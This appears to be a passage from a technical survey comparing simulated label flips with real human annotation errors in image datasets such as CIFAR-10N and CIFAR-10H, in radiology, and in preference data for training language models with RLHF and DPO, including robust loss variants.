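To compare simulated flips with human mistakes, researchers need a dataset that has both the labels people gave and the correct ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, built two such datasets by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treat the original labels as correct.

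### A crowd relabels CIFAR

In CIFAR-10N, each of the 50,000 photographs has three labels from a pool of 747 workers. Workers labelled ten photographs at a time, with a two-minute limit and a base payment of three cents. Wei and colleagues blocked people who answered in fixed patterns but rejected nobody for inaccuracy. A single label is wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority label, or a random one of the three if all differ, lowers the noise rate to 9.0%. Wei and colleagues also assembled a "worst" set, which no real group of annotators produced. It uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, and its noise rate is 40.2%.

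These rates show that the workers' errors must have been concentrated on some of the photographs, unlike independent uniform flips, which would have left the majority wrong on only 6.0% of photographs. Even if all the wrong labels for a photograph went to the same class, independent errors would raise that figure only to 8.3%. All three workers chose the same wrong class on about 0.5% of the photographs, or some 250, whereas uniform flips would produce about three such cases.

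The errors also varied during the project. Wei and colleagues randomly divided the photographs into ten batches, so the batches were about equally difficult. The last column of the table shows the majority error that independent uniform flips would give.

| Batch | Single label wrong | Majority wrong | Majority wrong under uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (cleanest) | 13.3% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 (noisiest) | 25.1% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
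| All ten | 17.7% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers deliberately submitted careless labels in batch 3. Consistent with this, voting removed about as many errors in that batch as it would have if the errors were random flips. In batch 5, voting left twice as many errors as expected if workers made mistakes independently, presumably because careful workers mislabel the same difficult photographs. Better annotators may therefore make fewer errors, but random flips may imitate those errors less well.

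For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each photograph, first choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it. The class was wrong 40.2% of the time and the group 25.6% of the time, so nearly two thirds of the errors crossed into another group. The class-dependent flips that Hu and Ma used on CIFAR-100 never cross groups, although the groups they used differ slightly from those the workers saw. Most classes were mistaken mainly for fewer than four others, and about 20% of snakes and worms were swapped. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong class, which put them past the tolerance limit even though the overall noise rate was 40%.

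Some of these "errors" are questionable. For example, several photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers often chose "man", which is also correct. Simulated flips between similar-looking classes do not reproduce this kind of disagreement.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected many more labels per photograph, about 51 each. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements by 2,571 people on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Only about 5% of the judgements are wrong, compared with 18% in CIFAR-10N. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference partly to attention checks, but these removed only 14 people, who could have added at most half a percentage point of errors. Other differences probably matter more. Peterson and colleagues trained people first, set no time limit, and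 paid 0.75 cents per photograph, compared with a base rate of 0.3 cents in CIFAR-10N. The noise rate measured in one project is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even for the same task.

Wei and colleagues also list Animal-10N, which has 50,000 training photographs of look-alike animals in ten classes and a noise rate of 8%. They caution that its collection process was not representative.

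### What human errors do to a network

To isolate the effect of which photographs people mislabel, Wei and colleagues generated synthetic labels from the transition matrix of the human ones. The two sets have the same noise rate and confusions between classes, but the synthetic flips fall on random photographs within each class. The table shows test accuracy after training on each set. ELR helps keep a network's predictions close to its early ones, and matrix correction, described in the previous section, multiplies predictions by a transition matrix.

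| Method | One label (17% wrong): human | Synthetic | "Worst" (40% wrong): human | Synthetic | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong): human | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 91.0% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Matrix correction | 86.9% | 91.7% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| GCE | 87.6% | 91.4% | 80.7% | 87.1% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| *Co-teaching* | 90.3% | 91.0% | 83.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
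| ELR | 91.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% | 58.9% | 60.0% |

Ordinary training on clean labels reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The human errors in a single set of labels lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, about four times as much as synthetic flips from the same matrix. A network trained on human labels with 17% wrong did slightly worse than one trained on synthetic labels with 40% wrong. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more readily than synthetic ones, and suggest this is because people mislabel ambiguous photographs.

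Human errors are not always harder for a network than synthetic ones, and the gap depends on the learner and the task. ELR did better with human errors than with synthetic ones on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 most methods' scores on the two kinds of label differed by about a point or less.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether errors depend on the photograph. They divided each class into five clusters of similar photographs and compared how often each wrong label occurred in each cluster. If errors depended only on the class, the rates would be roughly the same in all five clusters. In CIFAR-10N, the rates differed far more than chance would explain for every class except "automobile". In CIFAR-100N, they differed significantly for only about half of the classes. They conclude that errors in the other half may depend only on the class, but the test may have missed smaller differences because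 each class has only 500 photographs with one label each.

### Measuring the distance to human labels

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, measured how closely three simulations match the human labels in CIFAR-10H. The first used the predictions of ten deliberately imperfect networks, trained on part of the CIFAR-10 training data, as noisy labels for the test photographs. The second flipped labels at random according to the networks' confusion matrix, and the third flipped them uniformly at random. Because the noise rate in CIFAR-10H is much lower than in the simulations, the researchers repeated its wrong labels until the rates matched.

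The comparison uses the mean total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the human and simulated shares of each label on a photograph, halves the sum and averages the result over all photographs. Suppose people call a photograph "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, while a simulation gives 90% "cat" and 10% "fox". The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance for that photograph is 0.3. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when people and the simulation have no label in common.

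| Noise rate | Uniform flips | Class-dependent flips | Imperfect networks | No flips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 | 0.130 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.217 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 | 0.524 |

The networks' labels were the closest to the human labels at every noise rate, and uniform flips were the furthest. But the improvement over uniform flips was only 13% at the lowest noise rate and 6% at the highest.

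The last column is a baseline that follows from the definition. If a simulation leaves every label clean, its distance on each photograph is the share of people who got that photograph wrong, so the average is the human noise rate. On this measure, clean labels are closer to human labels than the labels from any of the three simulations. Most simulated errors must therefore fall on photographs that people label correctly, or go to classes that people don't choose.

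A small distance also doesn't show that the errors would have the same effect on training. The measure is calculated separately for each photograph, without regard to who gave which label, so it can't distinguish annotators who err independently from those who err together. The class-dependent flips in the comparison were based on the networks' confusions, and a matrix of human confusions might have come closer to the human errors. Those errors came from careful workers, so repeating them may not reproduce the errors of hurried workers. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work that generated labels with a nearest-neighbour search, but they didn't measure the distance for those labels.

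When Gu and colleagues trained networks on the simulated labels, the results depended on the number of classes. With two classes, most methods did worse on labels from imperfect networks than on uniform flips at the same noise rate. They attribute this to the networks' mistakes lying near the border between the classes, where correct labels matter most. On CIFAR-100, most methods did better on the networks' labels, because mislabelling one mammal as another preserves the distinction between mammals and vehicles. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Nearest-neighbour flips can't reproduce the two-class result, because with two classes they are the same as random flips.

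### Human errors in clusters

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, asked which human errors a network learns without memorising them. They trained 1,500 networks on one of the single-label sets from CIFAR-10N, each time leaving out a random 30% of a group of photographs. For each photograph, they compared how often networks predicted its given label when it was in the training data and when it was left out. Networks predict a memorised label often only when the photograph was in the training data. If they predict a wrong label often in both cases, they must have learned it from other photographs.

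Human errors fell into this second group much more often than synthetic flips from the same transition matrix did. Lim and colleagues took the human errors with both probabilities above 60% and located them in the feature space of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. Many formed tight clusters inside their correct class, and their wrong label was usually that of the nearest other class. The deer in one cluster were mostly labelled "horse", and the aeroplanes in another were mostly labelled "ship" or "bird". Some of the deer looked like moose, which have no class in CIFAR-10.

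The way Lim and colleagues selected these errors made some clustering likely. A network is likely to predict "horse" for an unseen deer if similar deer in the training set are labelled "horse", so the selection favours errors with similar errors nearby. The clusters therefore show that some human errors occur close together, but not that most do. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) avoids this selection by mapping all the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N. It finds regions dense with errors, which uniform flips at the same 40.2% noise rate don't produce. According to the paper, a program that chooses which examples to label could waste much of its budget in these regions.

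To simulate the clusters, Lim and colleagues reduce the CLIP features to a two-dimensional map and pick random points within each class. They then flip every label within a chosen radius of these points to the class with the nearest centre. They compare this method with a generator that makes flips more likely near the border between classes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Co-teaching+* is a variant of *Co-teaching*, and LRA-Diffusion uses the labels of photographs that are similar in CLIP space.

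| Method | 35% noise, border | 35% noise, clusters | 70% noise, border | 70% noise, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 27.2% |
| GCE | 84.7% | 77.7% | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| *Co-teaching+* | 67.1% | 61.0% | 35.4% | 18.3% |
| LRA-Diffusion | 97.1% | 91.7% | 47.2% | 18.6% |
| LRA-Diffusion with soft labels | 97.3% | 92.8% | 49.2% | 19.1% |

Every method did worse with clustered errors. A network that learned the wrong label in every flipped cluster and the correct label elsewhere would score about 65% at 35% noise and about 30% at 70% noise. At 35% noise, most methods beat 65%, LRA-Diffusion by a wide margin. The two-dimensional map may help explain this, since photographs that are neighbours on it can be further apart in the full feature space, where some of their neighbours keep correct labels. At 70% noise, no method reached 30%.

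Lim and colleagues propose the soft labels in the last row as a remedy. They mix each photograph's label with those of its 100 nearest neighbours, hoping that the more distant neighbours lie outside the mislabelled cluster. On CIFAR-100 at 35% noise, this raised LRA-Diffusion's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.8%. Soft labels can't help if the cluster is so large that all 100 neighbours have the same wrong label.

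Nearest-neighbour flips resemble human errors only in which wrong label they assign. A deer that looks like a horse is labelled "horse", much as people would label it, but the deer to be flipped are selected at random. In a human cluster, most of the labels may be wrong even when the overall noise rate is the same. In a simulated cluster, every label within the radius is wrong.

The transition matrices in CIFAR-10N suggest that human errors fall between uniform and nearest-neighbour flips. Wei and colleagues describe the matrices as a mixture in which each class's labels often flip to one or more similar classes and rarely to any other. A closer imitation of human errors would therefore combine nearest-neighbour flips, noise rates that vary by region and a small share of uniform flips.

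### Fatigue

Annotator fatigue is a common justification for random flips, but most measurements of its effect come from radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews experiments in which doctors read test images when rested and when tired. The first, second and fourth rows of the table compare the same people at different times, and the third compares two matched groups. The last row is from clinical practice, and counts cases where the first report differed from the final one in a way that could have affected the patient.

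| Task | Sample | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures, before and after a day's work | 40 readers, 60 cases | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.852 |
| Lung nodules, before and after a day's work | 22 trainees | 79% | 75% |
| Major fractures, after eight hours' work | 20 rested, 20 tired | AUC 0.944 | AUC 0.945 |
| Bone images, after a night shift | 12 readers | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Major discrepancies, last two hours of a long shift | 10 trainees, 8,062 images | 1% | 2% |

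A day's work lowered performance by at most three or four points, and 22 experienced radiologists in the lung-nodule experiment showed no loss. The night shift had a much larger effect, but only 12 people took part.

The largest trial found no harm from fatigue within a reading session. It included more than a million women in the English breast-screening programme, where two readers examine each mammogram in batches of about 35. Half of the pairs read their batches in the same order, so both readers would be tired for the same cases, while in the other half one reader worked in reverse order. If attention declined during a batch, the first group should have missed more cancers, but the detection rates were almost the same (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, which suggests that they became more precise.

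Evidence on whether night work increases errors is mixed. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a study in which radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. It also cites major discrepancy rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT angiography scans. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports slightly fewer corrections to emergency reports at night, though the difference was not significant. Night staff at that hospital handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and had 24 hours of rest before each shift.

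Crowd workers can stop whenever they like, which may protect their accuracy. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that long-term workers' accuracy dropped by an average of 1.5% over their careers, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that workers take breaks or quit when tired. None of these measurements suggests that fatigue alone would produce the 40% or 80% noise rates common in simulations.

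A text dataset shows a steeper decline, but in agreement between annotators rather than accuracy. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means that two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels also grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

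Fatigue is only one possible explanation. With the dataset's overall mix of labels, a random order alone gives runs averaging about 1.6 labels, and a batch with fewer positive tweets would have longer runs even if the annotators were alert. The later batches also coincided with university deadlines, so the annotators, who were students, labelled the same tweet at increasingly different times. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The labelling tool hid their answers from each other, but annotators who reach the same tweet within a minute may be working side by side, which would make their agreement weak evidence of accuracy. The dataset has no independent clean labels to check their answers against.

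### What independent flips leave out

A simulation that draws every flip separately can't reproduce the tendency of human errors to come in runs. If the examples are in random order, this matters little to a learner that trains on the finished dataset, because a tired annotator's mistakes then fall on a random selection of examples. It does matter if the order has a pattern, such as when all the recordings of one patient come together. It also matters in active learning, where the weighted search described earlier would treat five wrong answers in a row as almost conclusive, because at 10% noise, independent errors would produce such a run only once in 100,000.

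Runs of errors can also contain useful information. Suppose an annotator choosing between two classes is wrong 5% of the time when alert and 45% when tired, and is tired for a third of the labels. The overall noise rate is about 18%, and by the sample bound for random flips, 100 of these labels are worth about 40 clean ones. If the learner knew when the annotator was tired and weighted the labels accordingly, the same 100 labels would be worth about 54 clean ones. Simulations with a constant noise rate can't show this benefit of recording when each label was made.

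An annotator's answer can also depend on the previous item. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed radiologists artificial lesions on mammograms and asked them to reproduce each lesion's shape. Among the 13 who completed the experiment, the reported shape shifted on average 13% of the way towards the previous one. The effect occurred only between similar shapes in nearby positions and lasted for more than ten seconds. Untrained students showed a similar bias, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it.

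The bias can also go the other way. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts, they rated the next ones less subjective than they otherwise would have. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items in varying orders. Scores for different items were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end, probably because workers held back extreme scores until they had seen more items.

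Even when items come in random order, an annotator influenced by the previous item can make more errors on some classes than on others. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumour, and a reader repeats the previous answer without looking at the scan 10% of the time. The scan before a tumour is usually normal, so about 9% of tumour scans get the wrong label, compared with 1% of normal scans. The overall noise rate is below 2%, but the rate for tumour scans is nine times the rate for normal ones.

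Finally, the same person can make the same mistake repeatedly. An observer may consistently misjudge a particular shape, for example, so Manassi and colleagues checked that such personal biases did not explain their results. The average CIFAR-10N worker labelled 201 photographs, but the standard deviation was 329, so a few people labelled far more than average. If one of them believes that every pickup is an automobile, hundreds of labels may share the error. Simulated flips drawn separately for each photograph would scatter the same number of errors across unrelated photographs.

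### Errors in the test labels

The clean labels in these comparisons can also be wrong. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues audited ten popular test sets. A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked only those, so the average error rate they found, 3.3%, is a lower bound.

If the label errors in the test set were uniform random flips, they would hardly affect measured tolerance. In a ten-class test set with 3.3% wrong labels, a fall in true accuracy from 95% to 60% would be measured as a fall from 91.9% to 58.2%.

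Test errors that match the training errors are more misleading, as with the spam filter described earlier. Suppose people mislabel the same kinds of photograph in both the training and test sets, 3.3% of each, and a network trained on their labels copies only these mistakes. This network would score 100% on the test, while a perfect network trained with uniform flips would score 96.7%. The random flips would then appear more harmful than the human errors, even though only the human errors caused a network to make mistakes.

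The audit found that correcting the test labels did not change the rankings of models on these benchmarks, so wrong test labels may matter little in ordinary comparisons. They matter more for small differences near the top of the scale. For example, soft labels improved LRA-Diffusion by only 0.2 points under 35% border noise, and a handful of wrong test labels could account for that gap.

### Worst case or easy case?

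*SoQal* describes random flips as an extreme case, and there are good reasons to think that human errors are milder. People rarely reach noise rates of 80%, and their wrong labels often contain information. If some people label a photograph of a cat "dog", that shows the cat looks somewhat like a dog, whereas a random flip to "truck" shows nothing about the photograph. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10H with either the official label or the full distribution of human answers. Using the full distribution raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs of less familiar subjects, such as zebras in the "horse" class. However, this benefit came from having about 51 answers per photograph, and a project that collects only one can't tell a rare slip from a common confusion.

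The opposing view is that random flips are an easy case, so methods tested on them look better than they are. The experiments of Oyen and colleagues fit this view, since badly placed errors did harm at low noise rates. The CIFAR-10N results also support it, since ordinary training lost about four times as much accuracy with real human errors as with synthetic flips. Those synthetic flips already followed human confusions between classes, and uniform flips would probably have done even less damage on ten classes.

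Both views can be correct. High rates of random flips severely test whether a learner can cope with few correct labels, but they don't test what happens when the wrong label is the most common one in a region. For tasks with two or ten classes, most of the evidence supports the view that random flips are easier to handle than human errors. The evidence is less clear with a hundred classes, because Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between human and synthetic errors, and Gu and colleagues found uniform flips harder than labels from imperfect networks.

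Simulated flips overstate the accuracy of some methods more than others, so they can lead a project to choose the wrong one. On CIFAR-10, *Co-teaching* scored a point below ordinary training with synthetic labels at 40% noise, but six points above it with human labels at the same noise rate.

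## Flipped human preferences in training language models and agents

Much of the human feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons rather than class labels. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a flip swaps the winner and the loser. Because there are only two possible labels, uniform random and nearest-neighbour flips are the same, and the limit on the flip rate a learner can tolerate is one half.

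Two common methods train language models on these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable.

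### The Bradley–Terry model with flips

Both approaches usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If Δr is the reward of the first answer minus the reward of the second, the model gives the probability that a person chooses the first as

σ(Δr) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr)).

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. In DPO, an answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training.

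Now suppose that a random flip reverses each choice with probability ε, whatever the answers are. People then appear to choose the first answer with probability

(1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr).

The table shows the effect of 20% flips. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities, and without flips they equal Δr.

| Reward gap Δr | Better answer chosen, no flips | Better answer chosen, 20% flips | Log-odds with 20% flips |
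|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the better answer still wins more often, and it wins more often as the gap grows. But the observed log-odds can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped. At that rate, a reward model trained without correcting for the flips will estimate a gap of 5 to be only about 2.4 times as large as a gap of 1.

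This compression preserves the ranking of two answers but can reverse the ranking of two language models. Suppose model A's answers are 1 point below the best available on three prompts, and model B's answer is 5 points below on one prompt. A loses 3 points in total and B loses 5, so A is better. With the compressed gaps, A loses 1.71 and B loses 1.36, so training would favour B, whose mistakes are rarer but more serious.

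*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) builds flips into its model by assuming that people answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, because they make some mistakes even when one option is far better. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the flip rate is 5%. The predicted probability that someone prefers an option becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δr), where σ is the logistic function and Δr is the learned reward for that option minus the reward for the other. The adjustment limits the effect of a single mistake. If the learned gap is 10 points and someone picks the worse option, the cross-entropy loss is 10 without the adjustment and about 3 with it.

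### Errors between nearly equal answers

Just as annotators can confuse two classes that look alike, they can confuse two answers of nearly equal quality when comparing them. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this. With a reward gap of 0.2, it predicts that people will pick the worse answer 45% of the time.

These errors don't bias the learned rewards, and they help show how much better one answer is than another, because more people pick the worse answer when the two are close. If everyone always picked the better answer, their choices would reveal only the order of the answers.

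The noise rate η, here the probability that someone picks the answer with the lower reward, therefore depends on both the rate of random flips and the gap between the two rewards. With 20% random flips, η is 43% for a gap of 0.5 and 20% for a gap of 5. A dataset full of close comparisons will have a high noise rate even if the raters are careful.

Raters who share a bias cause a different problem. Suppose they overrate the longer answer by 1 point. When the shorter answer is actually 0.5 points better, they choose the longer one 62% of the time. This error rate exceeds the tolerance limit, so the reward model learns the wrong order for such pairs.

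### How often people disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates for preference data. The rates were 19–37% for crowd workers judging answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and 21–37% for reward models on several datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise lower, between 5% and 20%.

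Part of the difference may come from counting disagreements as errors. Two raters who independently make errors on 20% of pairs will disagree on 32% of them. If the MT-Bench figures measure how often two equally reliable people disagree, they correspond to noise rates of only about 11–25%. Raters can also disagree because they want different things from an answer or, as *RE-PO* notes, because their instructions were inconsistent.

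### Simulated teachers for robots

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. In further experiments, a simulated teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered a simulated teacher that never errs unrealistic and designed several fallible ones. The "mistake" teacher flips 10% of its choices at random. The "stochastic" teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly when two clips have similar rewards. The "myopic" teacher gives less weight to earlier moments, multiplying the weight by 0.9 for each step back in time, so a moment ten steps before the end of the clip counts 35% as much as the last one. It makes no random errors, but it consistently prefers a robot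 that stumbles early to one that stumbles late.

Two leading methods performed fairly well with teachers that gave only correct labels but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. This is surprising for a flip rate of 10%, which should require only 1.6 times as many labels according to the earlier sample bound. One likely reason is that training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates, so a small error in the reward model can greatly change what the agent does. Some methods also select the pairs on which several reward models disagree most for labelling. If those pairs are closely matched, a stochastic teacher's labels for them will be especially noisy.

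Later methods try to detect the wrong choices. RIME (2024) treats comparisons as correct when the current reward model predicts them well, and reverses some that the model strongly contradicts. TREND (2025) uses three reward models, which pass each other the comparisons that look correctly labelled. According to Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, RIME performs well with up to 30% of labels flipped uniformly at random and TREND with up to 40%, although TREND also needs demonstrations of the task.

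Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depend on the clips. The table shows its average score over five runs on three simulated walking and running tasks. The standard deviations were often above 100, so small differences between average scores mean little.

| Flipped comparisons | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| 30%, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
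| 30%, more often when the clips are similar | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| 30%, those with the closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| 30%, a mixture of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Even with random flips, Walker's score fell by more than half when noise rose from 10% to 30%. A claim that a method tolerates 30% noise can therefore mean only that it outperforms its rivals at that rate, even though the noise may still do it substantial harm.

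Errors on similar clips did less harm than random flips on Walker, but apparently more on the other two tasks. Li and colleagues point out that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Flipping the pairs with the closest predicted rewards is harsher because, like borderline flips, it leaves no correct comparisons among those pairs. The set of closest pairs also changes as the reward model learns, which makes the errors harder to detect. On HalfCheetah at 40% noise, the score was 309 with random flips and 2 with flips of the closest pairs.

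### Random flips in language-model training

Gao and colleagues needed clean labels to measure how flips affect a language model, so they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They then used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and to answer users. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's.

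Each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still gave a win rate above 50% at 45% noise, but made the model slightly worse at 50% noise. This pattern roughly fits the factor 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate, which falls by a quarter when noise rises from 10% to 20% and by half when it rises from 40% to 45%.

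Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with errors concentrated on close pairs and errors from a reward model with random inaccuracies. All three types did about equal harm at the same noise rate, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters more than the type. However, in all three cases the correct choice remained more likely than the wrong one for any given kind of pair, and none of the cases imitated raters who share a bias.

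Several variants of DPO try to correct for random flips. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards that choice with strength 1 − p, which never quite reaches zero. Conservative DPO (cDPO) subtracts the assumed flip rate ε from that strength, so the push stops at p = 1 − ε. This is the same cap as in the first table, and at an assumed flip rate of 20% the model's log-odds settle at 1.39.

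Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead correct the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Their method, rDPO, minimises

[(1 − ε) × loss for the observed choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the clean choice has loss a and its opposite has loss b. The observed choice is clean with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. The corrected loss, averaged over both cases, is exactly a because the terms in b cancel. As with a transition matrix, the correction magnifies chance variation. At ε = 0.4, it multiplies the loss of the observed choice by 3 and the loss of its opposite by −2. A large network can also make the corrected loss arbitrarily negative by becoming ever more certain of each observed choice, whether or not that choice is correct.

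Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that in all these variants a flipped pair keeps some influence even when the model is almost certain that the label is wrong. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's influence by a power of p, the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. With the default power of 2, a pair with a p of 5% has its influence multiplied by 0.0025. Robust classification losses, such as mean absolute error, protect against wrong labels in a similar way.

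In one experiment on OASST1, a collection of multilingual conversations, 40% of the choices were flipped at random, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the preferred human ones.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO (another robust variant) | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO gained about five points over ordinary DPO, while rDPO did slightly worse than no correction at all.

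The method also estimates the noise rate and flags suspected flipped pairs. On film reviews written by a small model, the estimate was accurate up to 20% noise but then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%. The estimate was almost perfect on the Golden HH dataset, but this is an easy test because GPT-4 rewrote many of the preferred answers, which makes flipped pairs stand out.

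Fujisawa and colleagues applied the method to the original human choices in Anthropic's HH dataset and estimated that about 25% were wrong. After they removed the flagged pairs, ordinary DPO trained on the rest did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. In the examples they examined where a model should have refused a harmful request, both answers often supplied the information, and raters ranked such pairs inconsistently. Many of the flagged choices may therefore not be careless mistakes.

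No method can find every flip if the answers are close. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that, with one choice per pair, finding all the flips among n comparisons requires reward gaps of order log n. This is because, even without flips, people choose the worse answer in roughly n × e^(−Δr) comparisons when the gap is Δr. To have fewer than one such choice among 40,000 comparisons, every gap must exceed 10.6. At a gap of 2, people choose the worse answer 12% of the time.

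Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10–30% of the preference labels flipped. Their method's win rate didn't fall as the noise rose, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Undoing the flips could at best match training on clean labels, so some of this gain must have another source, such as errors in the supposedly clean data or a loss that works better even without noise.

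### Flips that depend on the answers

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) expect raters to make more mistakes on some pairs of answers, for instance when the answers are long or hard to read. They simulated this by scoring each pair on features such as the answers' lengths and flipping the preference for every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. Whole groups of similar pairs then lack the correct choice, as did the strip of borderline flips.

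Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same formula as Christiano and colleagues but gives each pair its own flip rate, which a small second model predicts from the pair's features. The table shows how often the trained models correctly ranked clean pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. ROPO is another robust variant of DPO.

| Loss | Pythia-1B, 20% flips | Pythia-1B, 40% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 20% flips | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% flips |
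|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 59.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| rDPO | 61.7% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| ROPO | 58.9% | 54.1% | 75.8% | 66.6% |
| FA-DPO | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

At 40% flips, the corrections that use one flip rate for all pairs barely helped, and rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. FA-DPO did as well at 40% as at 20%, but it had an advantage because the simulation generated flips with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to predict them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths, but human mistakes may not follow such a formula. If raters often reject long answers, the method also can't easily distinguish mistakes about long answers from a real dislike of them. A similar ambiguity arises in estimating annotators' transition matrices.

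Flipping 10% of the preference labels in Golden HH lowered the win rate of Pythia-1B trained with ordinary DPO from 87.0% to 34.1%, so training left the model worse than before. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, raising the noise from 10% to 20% lowered performance by less than ten points. The setups differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the damage depends on more than the noise rate.

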